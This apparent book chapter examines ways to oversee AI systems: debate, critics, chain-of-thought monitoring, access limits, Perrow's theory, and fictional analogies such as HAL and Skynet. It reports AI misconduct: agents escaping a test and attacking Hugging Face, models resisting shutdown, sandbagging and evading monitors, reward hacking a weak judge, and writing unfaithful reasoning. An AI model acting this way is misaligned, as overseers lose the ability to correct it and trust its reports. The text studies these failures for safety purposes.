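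## Ways to oversee a system one does not fully understand

People may still be able to oversee an agent even if, like the reviewer in the last section, they can read fewer than a quarter of its actions. A shop owner who knows no accounting can catch a dishonest bookkeeper by comparing the books with the bank's statements, and she can limit her losses by requiring a second signature on large cheques. She needs a check that is easier than keeping the books herself, or a limit that holds whatever the bookkeeper does. So the fact that people can't follow every detail isn't enough to establish premise 4, which is true only if no such checks and limits work well enough for learned systems. Developers have tried checking models with other AI systems, reading what a model writes while it works, and restricting what it can do.

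### Debate between AI systems

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods, usually involving other AI systems, that help people judge work they could not check on their own. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them.

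The debate proposal relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial division, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Most questions can't be checked that quickly. In a debate, though, each side gains by pointing to the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may have to settle only that step. If one system claims that a 10,000-line program is sound and its opponent names an input that crashes it, the judge can run the program on that input without reading the code. Debate can fail if a false case is so long and tangled that the opponent can't point to any one error.

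In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters, both language models, could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater defended one for three rounds, in at most 150 words a round. A tool marked the quotations that appeared in the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

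| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive by having each generate several arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. When models acted as judges, they were more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive advisers. An adviser's persuasiveness helps a false answer as much as a true one, but in a debate the side with the right answer had the easier job.

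These judges lacked information rather than ability, since they could have answered most of the questions by reading the stories. The quotation tool gave them facts they could trust. Someone judging a proof she can't follow is worse off, because she can already see the whole text and quotations from it would tell her nothing new.

People who judge a debate also start with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser did not help overall. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten technologies that most people know little about and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from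 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference.

That is a real gain, but more than 40% of the judgments were still wrong. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be chance. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges had been more accurate than people, so researchers can't yet assume that either kind of judge is better.

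### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They used the Elo rating from chess, in which a player's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

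The researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In debate, two models try to convince a judge. In the third game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In the fourth, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor. The researchers rated each model in each role and compared those ratings with its general rating from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the programming game, general ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the inspector, mainly because weaker models often failed to produce a flaw that worked.

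A developer could oversee a much more capable system in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If the overseer's role carries an advantage worth 400 Elo points and the final system is rated 800 points above the first overseer, a single step leaves the overseer effectively 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. Two steps of 400 points succeed 50% of the time each and 25% together. Four steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each and 33% together. Eight steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each but only 27% together. Smaller steps therefore help only up to a point. If the role carried no advantage, a single step would be best, but it would usually fail.

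Engels and colleagues estimated that, at a gap of 400 points in general rating, the best chain would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape game. The figure for debate was 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

These numbers come from simple games in which the researchers told models to deceive, so they are not forecasts of how often people will lose control of AI. A model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to escape in reality, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people. The study's more lasting result is that the outcome depends on the task, so a method that works for debate may fail for code.

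### Critics, and who checks them

A simpler arrangement has one AI system propose an answer and another criticise it. Earlier research found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and logic puzzles in which the judge could see everything. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

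The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked much less for themselves once a critic had responded, much like people with automation bias. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

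Critics can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that scored its answers. When the judge scored answers alone, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% in training that used the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two.

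In early trials, however, the critic won nearly every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. The researchers limited criticisms to 150 words, but this also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that unless designers restrict a critic, it will usually learn to exploit the judge.

This raises the question of who checks the checker. METR had that problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of that model's own conduct. Adding another checker helps most if it makes different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 20% of violations will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but the full 20% if they miss the same ones. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in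 the Brazilian magazine Exame. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process its systems' full written reasoning, and the institute said this made its tests less effective.

The regress can end where someone can check a fact without trusting any model, such as whether a quotation appears in a text or an input crashes a program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out conditions for this when a person does the checking. It uses two numbers: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these are at most 20% and 10%. A false claim then survives one check at most 30% of the time, and five checks at most

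0.30⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about one time in 400. The limits have to hold whatever the model has already told the person, because its answers can influence which questions she asks next. Someone also has to establish the two numbers. That is feasible for arithmetic or code, but much harder for a claim such as "this economic policy will work", where no quick check exists and a judge has little more than the arguments to go on.

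### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An overseer can learn things from this text that a model's actions alone may not show. For example, an agent that deletes a log might be freeing disk space or removing evidence, and its written reasoning may show which. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and might not remain available.

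OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point in the records more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system uses detectors to look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then read its reasoning and actions. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what kind of trouble to look for.

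Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for such monitoring to work:

1. The model needs to write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour from it.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching actions alone.

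Models need less written reasoning than they used to. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) gave models over 30,000 questions and allowed no written reasoning. They measured difficulty by how long a task takes a person, and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about once a year for six years, and it passed three minutes with GPT-5.5. Their middle estimate for 2030 is above 25 minutes, with a wide margin of error. If harmful plans need more thought than models can do without writing, monitors could still see them in the written reasoning, but nobody knows how much thought such plans need. Researchers have also built experimental models that reason in internal numbers instead of text, though no leading developer has confirmed releasing one.

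Readable text may still give a false account of how a model reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, as Claude did when it described how it had added 36 and 59. Or it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words have little to do with that computation.

In 2025 Anthropic gave models test questions with a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, as Exame reports. The same article describes later work showing that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it, so these percentages may understate how faithful the reasoning was. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning during training can make matters worse, because the model may learn to leave out that reasoning and still misbehave.

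### What developers reported in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that has little control over its written reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

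OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and stressed that most of these results came from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra was better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks.

That last figure is difficult to interpret because the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor detects. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the same amount of misbehaviour would produce half as many flags for Astra. Astra was also better at staying within its instructions in other tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But improvements in behaviour become harder to measure as monitoring gets weaker.

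Other developers reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't compare the results directly. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the same measurements and let qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning. They also note that OpenAI released Astra despite its own findings, so embarrassment alone may not preserve this form of oversight.

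Written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute, a newer OpenAI model reviewed records of Astra's actions and missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also received Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%, Exame reports. OpenAI's document on the model does not give the number of records or explain the result. A plausible justification may have made the monitor less likely to flag a violation, much as the AI's suggestion reassured the radiologists. In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not, so a company has to test whether the text helps its own monitor.

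OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both are indirect measures of how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but the researchers concluded that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way.

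The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. Nobody has yet shown that the method would restore what Astra lost.

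### Limits that don't depend on understanding

A company can also restrict what an agent can do. An agent that books travel needs access to calendars and some money, but not to the payroll. If the company's bank caps the agent's payments at $500 a day, a day's loss can't exceed $500, whether the agent misreads a request or exploits a loophole. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. The agent must not be able to change or bypass the limit, and someone has to test the limit, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Restrictions also reduce the useful work an agent can do.

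Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. Suppose a fault harms one user in 200. If a company releases its system to 1,000 users first, the chance that at least one of them meets the fault is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or over 99%, and about five people suffer harm. A release to a million users at once would harm about 5,000. This works less well for rare faults. One that affects one user in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing among the first 1,000. It also works only if someone notices the harm, and if the early users resemble the later ones.

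Reversible actions give a reviewer more time. If the company in the last section had held its agent's outgoing messages until the end of the day, the reviewer could have stopped the email that exposed a customer's file. Companies can also keep deleted files for a month and make large payments wait overnight. These delays slow the work down, and they don't help with tasks that have to happen at once.

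Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's surprises. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of near misses to a system run by NASA. Such reports would also provide the counts needed for Turing and Good's estimate of how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind. If OpenAI has kept most of its losses of control private, as California alleges, outsiders have had too few reports to make that estimate well.

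### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they believe people can keep AI under control. Their proposed controls include auditing, monitoring, least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs), fail-safes (which put a system in a safe state when something breaks) and circuit breakers (which halt it when it passes a set limit). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They expect companies to take a long time to build products around new AI methods and reorganise work, which gives institutions time to adapt. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

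Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track" in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

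The journalist Derek Thompson responded to their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that the effects on jobs have been slow so far, but he thinks AI is abnormal because some of its risks emerge without warning and are unknown even to its developers. He believes this justifies extraordinary government action, including bans on selling dangerous products. Another critic, oliviahelens, also accepts much of the argument about jobs in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, but thinks it is more important to ask whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

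Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing that restricting dangerous models would gain only a few months because developers of freely downloadable models soon catch up. Governments would then have to control more and more research to keep the restrictions working. Their main precedent is computer security, where automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools to fix flaws, helped by rewards for people who report them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to improve resilience.

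Thompson's point about unknown risks supports both sides. A ban has to specify what is dangerous, which is difficult if nobody knows, while backups help after any attack. But resilience only works if people survive the harm and can repair it, and some unknown harms might not allow that. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply also deals mainly with people who misuse AI. Slow adoption doesn't protect against an accident during testing, when a model may have no customers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

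### Anticipatory thinking

Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, who teach management and information systems at McGill University, think companies should use any slowdown in AI development to practise anticipation. In an article that Down To Earth republished in September 2026, they distinguish anticipation from prediction. A family that insures its house against floods is acting on the possibility of a flood without predicting one.

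One recommended approach is for the team overseeing an agent to ask what it can reach, what it can change as well as read, and what would reveal a failed assumption in time to respond. The team then supposes that the agent has gained access it was never meant to have, and asks what it could do with that access and what might become possible afterward. These questions suit unforeseen events because they start from what the agent could affect. For example, a team can ask what would happen if agents could communicate with each other before it has worked out how they might do so.

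Blanchette and Vaast also explain why people fail to act on warnings. Fifty years of research on organisations has found that pieces of a warning often reach different people, and nobody puts them together. If no harm follows a warning, people then treat it as evidence that the risk is acceptable. This fits OpenAI's response to the agents' message board in June fairly well.

In 24 crisis simulations, teams that systematically anticipated what might happen made more relevant decisions. This is modest evidence that anticipation works, since it doesn't show that such teams would have prevented a real accident. A list of imagined futures can also omit the one that happens.

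### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no amount of care could prevent accidents in some systems. He developed this view after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps couldn't deliver any because someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Nobody had anticipated this combination of faults, although none of them was extraordinary.

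In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *complex interactions* and *tight coupling*. Complex interactions are those in which parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads rapidly to the next, the steps have a fixed order, and operators have little time to stop and think. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

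Adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because each one is another part that might interact with the rest. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one more safeguard adds another 100. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate installed as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safeguards may also encourage managers to run a system faster. Perrow also argued that operators need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions exactly. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and accepting other risky technologies only with tighter restrictions.

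Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with cases of such systems running for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Staff there train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Authority also shifts during an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. This partly resolves Perrow's conflict, because the same crew can follow strict routines on an ordinary day and let the person with the best information decide in a crisis.

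The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected that history to favour the optimists, since no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But he found a series of close calls, some involving the safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Both theories are hard to test, because a long record without disaster may reflect good management or good luck, and Perrow gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling.

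AI agents clearly meet Perrow's first condition because their interactions can be unplanned and hard to see, as when supposedly isolated agents set up a message board. If 1,200 agents can exchange messages, there are 719,400 pairs that could interact. Overseers depend on indirect information, such as written reasoning, which may be as misleading as the light at Three Mile Island. Many agents also run on the same model, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once.

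Whether agents are tightly coupled depends on how people use them. An agent acts in seconds, and the next program may act on its output before anyone looks at it. But an agent can usually do its steps in a different order or try another method, and its owner can add a delay, which isn't possible with an overheating reactor. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read is loosely coupled. Perrow's warning applies most directly to an agent that trades shares or defends a network against attack, because it may have to act at once.

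AI companies will find it hard to copy the high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews and reactor operators have worked with their equipment for years and know it closely, while AI companies replace their models several times a year and can't fully explain any of them. The companies can still reward people who report trouble, and keep delays and approvals for actions that are hard to undo. But each delay costs money and will look unnecessary because of the agents' good record.

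## The science-fiction comparisons used in public debate

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), two astronauts let the computer HAL 9000 run their ship, partly because no computer of its series has ever made an error. Commentators often use HAL to explain how people could lose control of AI, and they use other stories, some much older, in the same way. Most of these stories illustrate at least one premise of the argument about oversight fairly well, but they also mislead people about how AI systems go wrong.

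### A creature and two spells

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein assembles a creature from dead bodies, brings it to life and flees from it in horror. The creature learns to speak by watching a family, and later learns to read. People attack it or run away, and it murders Victor's young brother. When Victor breaks a promise to make it a companion, it kills his best friend and his bride. Victor planned none of this behaviour, which grew out of what the creature saw, read and suffered. The novel therefore illustrates premise 1, that no person writes a learned system's behaviour, better than many later stories about computers do.

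WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article about the Hugging Face break-in, gives the "Frankensteinian" question as "What if it breaks out?" In Shelley's novel, though, the creature's maker, Victor, abandons it, and it never breaks out of anything. Victor is not there to guide or restrain it while it learns, which is a failure of oversight (premise 4). The comparison is weakest on motive, because the creature kills out of loneliness and a desire for revenge, and METR's account of the agents that attacked Hugging Face includes neither motive.

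Wiener used two tales of magic in his 1960 warning about machines that act faster than people can correct them. One was Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water but forgets the words that stop it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water until the house floods. He sees the trouble at once but can do nothing about it, so the poem fits premise 4. It ends well only because the sorcerer comes home and knows the right words. OpenAI, by contrast, could switch its agents off, but nobody there had instructions that would reliably keep them to their assignment.

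The other tale, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), fits premise 2. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after a machine at their son's workplace kills him. The result satisfies the request but defeats its purpose, as when the racing boat scored points by circling in a lagoon.

In a modern version from *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026), a passenger tells an AI to get her to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows not to steal a car or run people over, and Rojas doubts that anyone could list every unacceptable method for a machine. But a leading chatbot of 2026 would recognise those exceptions too. Many of the agents in the July break-in noted that the attack was outside their assignment, so misreading the request was not their main problem. "The Monkey's Paw" describes training better than conversation, because a training score can reward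 anything that passes the test.

Comparing AI to magic also suggests that it has no known limits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, objects to this suggestion in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He argues that when people imagine a technology far beyond any they understand, they can't tell what it would be unable to do, and nobody can prove their claims about it wrong. Engineers can, however, find out what an actual agent has access to and how much computing power it has.

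### Why HAL kills the crew

HAL predicts that a part of the ship's antenna will fail, but the two astronauts on duty, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth also finds no fault. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole and three crew members in hibernation, then refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. He gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units until it stops working. A recording then reveals that the secret purpose of the voyage, which HAL had known all along, was to investigate evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence.

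The film never says outright why HAL kills, and commentators disagree. Rojas quotes an early screenplay by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, in which Mission Control blames a conflict between HAL's programming to tell the truth and its instructions to lie. Clarke used the same explanation in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*. Mondaq's *The AI Apocalypse* recounts that HAL concluded it would no longer have to lie to the crew if they were dead. But BGR's *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* argues that HAL decided on its own that human life was in the way. RealClearMarkets' *AI's HAL 9000 Problem, and What It Portends For the Future* (2026) describes the crew as a variable that HAL "optimized" out. In *'I'm afraid, Dave'*, Lala (2026) finds it terrifying that HAL calls itself a "conscious entity" and nobody in the film panics.

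If contradictory orders caused the killings, Mission Control could have prevented them by telling the crew the truth, but better orders might not have been enough if HAL worked out for itself that people were obstacles. Under both explanations, HAL illustrates premise 2, because the officials who planned the mission did not expect their computer to murder the crew.

Clarke's novel of *2001* also illustrates premise 3. In it, scientists have learned to grow artificial brains such as HAL's from neural networks, and the details of these brains would be millions of times too complex for people to understand. Clarke credits the breakthrough to two real scientists, Marvin Minsky and Turing's colleague I. J. Good. Commentators who treat HAL as an ordinary program written with the wrong priorities overlook this part of the story, which is the closest to current AI.

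### HAL and the shutdown experiments

Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an essay from November, compares *2001: A Space Odyssey* step by step with current AI. HAL turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it, and the essay claims that AI models resisted shutdown 97% of the time in tests by Palisade Research, a group in Berkeley, California. Palisade's paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), reported that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some cases "up to 97% of the time". The essay therefore presents the highest rate as the usual one. The rate also changed with the wording of the prompt, including how clearly it told the model to allow the shutdown.

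RealClearMarkets explains the results with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps. A system that is switched off can't finish any task, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no wish to live. Mondaq instead attributes the results to the system's instructions, as Clarke did with HAL, and concludes that better-written instructions would solve the problem.

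The experiments don't fit Mondaq's explanation well. HAL had two orders it could not reconcile. In one of Palisade's tests, Palisade told the models in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction, and some models disabled the shutdown script anyway. Resistance also increased when the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, where a developer puts standing orders that should outrank the user's. Clearer orders may help, but they were not enough in these tests. Mondaq does report caveats that much of the press left out. Palisade said that the models it tested posed no significant threat, that models can often tell when people are testing them, and that it could not say for certain why they resisted.

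The essay in Common Dreams is more convincing about where a model runs. Bowman has to reach only one room to shut down HAL, while a company may run copies of a model in data centres around the world. This makes shutdown harder, but "virtually impossible", the essay's description for future systems, goes too far. A company that controls all the copies can shut them down through its own systems, although it would lose that power if someone else obtained the parameters. The essay also claims that HAL was easy to understand because it was primitive, but Clarke wrote the opposite.

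### Skynet, a telephone network, a monster and a war game

Skynet illustrates premise 4. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military gives the network control of its strategic defences and removes people from the decisions. Skynet learns faster and faster and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its frightened operators try to shut it down, it starts a war that kills three billion people. It fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

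The realistic part of the Skynet story is the decision to remove people from control, which would be dangerous even if the system never became self-aware. In 1983 Oko, a Soviet warning system, registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the alarm, and no counterattack followed. Without a person to judge the alarm, the error could have started a war. The engineer Robert Marks recounts the incident in his 2019 Mind Matters essay *The Greatest Threat We Face From AI*.

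People also apply the name Skynet to systems that have little in common with it. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Israel's military uses Lavender, a program that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. WTOP News quotes a Reddit user who said that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. But Lavender produces a score, as the bank's formula does, and has no aims of its own. The Israeli military says that its analysts independently examine the targets. It is important to find out how much time and information those analysts have, and the comparison with Skynet doesn't help with this because the film has no analysts.

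Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story from the 1960s, involves many more machines. Satellites join the world's telephone networks into one system, which becomes conscious once it is complex enough. It acts chaotically at first, then interferes with financial markets, weapons, transport and industry. The Czech daily Hospodářské noviny retells the story to introduce a warning from a researcher who spent years at two leading AI companies. Of these stories, it best illustrates how unplanned interactions can produce the surprises of premise 2. Its mechanism is wrong, though, because joining more switches together does not create a mind. AI models get their abilities from training, and the agents in the July break-in could already hack before they found a way to exchange messages, which only helped them coordinate.

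In the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), an extinct people called the Krell have left behind a huge machine that turns thoughts into matter. They had forgotten that it would also obey their unconscious hatreds, and these "monsters from the id" destroyed them in a single night. The machine now turns the anger of the scientist Morbius into an invisible monster that kills his visitors, and he does not know that he is its source. *History Lessons from the Future* (Goldberg, 2026), an article in an engineering magazine, marks the film's 70th anniversary by drawing lessons from it about the hazards of AI.

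The film, unlike the tales of wishes, fits premise 2 because Morbius never asks for the monster. Learned systems can also pick up things people did not mean to supply, as the American health-care software did with unequal access to care. But the Krell machine draws on one living mind at a time, while a language model draws on the writing of millions of people and on its own trial and error, so its developers could not remove the danger by finding one person with bad thoughts.

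The closest match to the July incident is probably the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968). The inventor Richard Daystrom copied the patterns of his own mind into a computer called M-5, which takes command of the *Enterprise* for a war game. M-5 treats the exercise as a real attack, fires on other ships at full strength, kills everyone aboard one of them and stops the crew from disconnecting it. OpenAI's agents likewise did real damage in what their operators meant as an exercise. M-5's behaviour comes from a copied mind, which roughly corresponds to premise 1, and the crew's failure to disconnect it illustrates premise 4. The ending doesn't help engineers, because M-5 shuts itself down out of guilt after Captain Kirk convinces it that it has committed murder.

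### Headlines before and after July 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and "Skynet Day" became a nickname for the following day. The Associated Press article also ran in Turkey, as Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*. Its text was more careful than that headline and said that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". The Irish Times' *OpenAI agent's startling cyberhack* (2026) acknowledged that the incident was not the equivalent of Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, but predicted that more agents would break out.

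The Korean column *예견된 재난* ("A Foreseen Disaster"), in Kyunghyang Shinmun, began with films about AI that escapes control but rejected their usual explanation, that the AI is malicious or wants to revolt. The columnist thought the agents were using any available means to pursue the goal people had given them. The columnist considered the accident foreseeable because OpenAI had put very persistent models in a badly built test environment. This is close to the idea of a "foreseen unforeseen". But the columnist accepted OpenAI's account of the agents' motive, which METR later disputed.

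Two older articles, Andrew Smith's "Franken-algorithms" (Guardian, 2018) and Marks's essay of the following year, discuss a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona. According to Mind Matters, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour when its sensors registered her, about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 25 metres away.

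Smith used Frankenstein to describe layers of code that nobody fully understands. Marks used HAL as an example of what he considered the greatest threat from AI, "the thing that never occurred to the programmer". He argued that such cases multiply quickly as a system becomes more complex. If a car's software has to take account of 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene, for example, there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

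possible combinations, and one more fact doubles the number. Marks recommended testing, programmers who know the field well, and systems with narrow tasks. AI companies have since gone the other way on the last of these, by building agents for almost any task.

Frankenstein and HAL were a poor fit for the crash, because the car's software failed to recognise a person in time rather than defying anyone. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, written when AlphaGo's makers had just taught a program to navigate the London Underground, dismissed Hollywood's vision because AI had a long way to go. Critics of the comparison have needed a different argument since July 2026, when agents left their test environment and attacked an outside company without permission.

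### Four distortions

The stories share some misleading features, but none has all of them. The table shows four that matter for the argument about oversight.

| Story | Malice | Sudden awakening | A single machine or body | Explicit orders or programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | Yes, after people reject the creature | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" | No | Yes, by a spell | Until the broom splits | Yes |
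| "The Monkey's Paw" | Yes, in the spell | No | Yes | Yes |
| HAL 9000 | Disputed | No | Yes | Partly |
| Skynet | Yes | Yes | No, though it builds robots | No, it learns |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Forbidden Planet* | Yes, the user's own | No | Yes | No |
| M-5 | No | No | Yes | No, it copies a mind |

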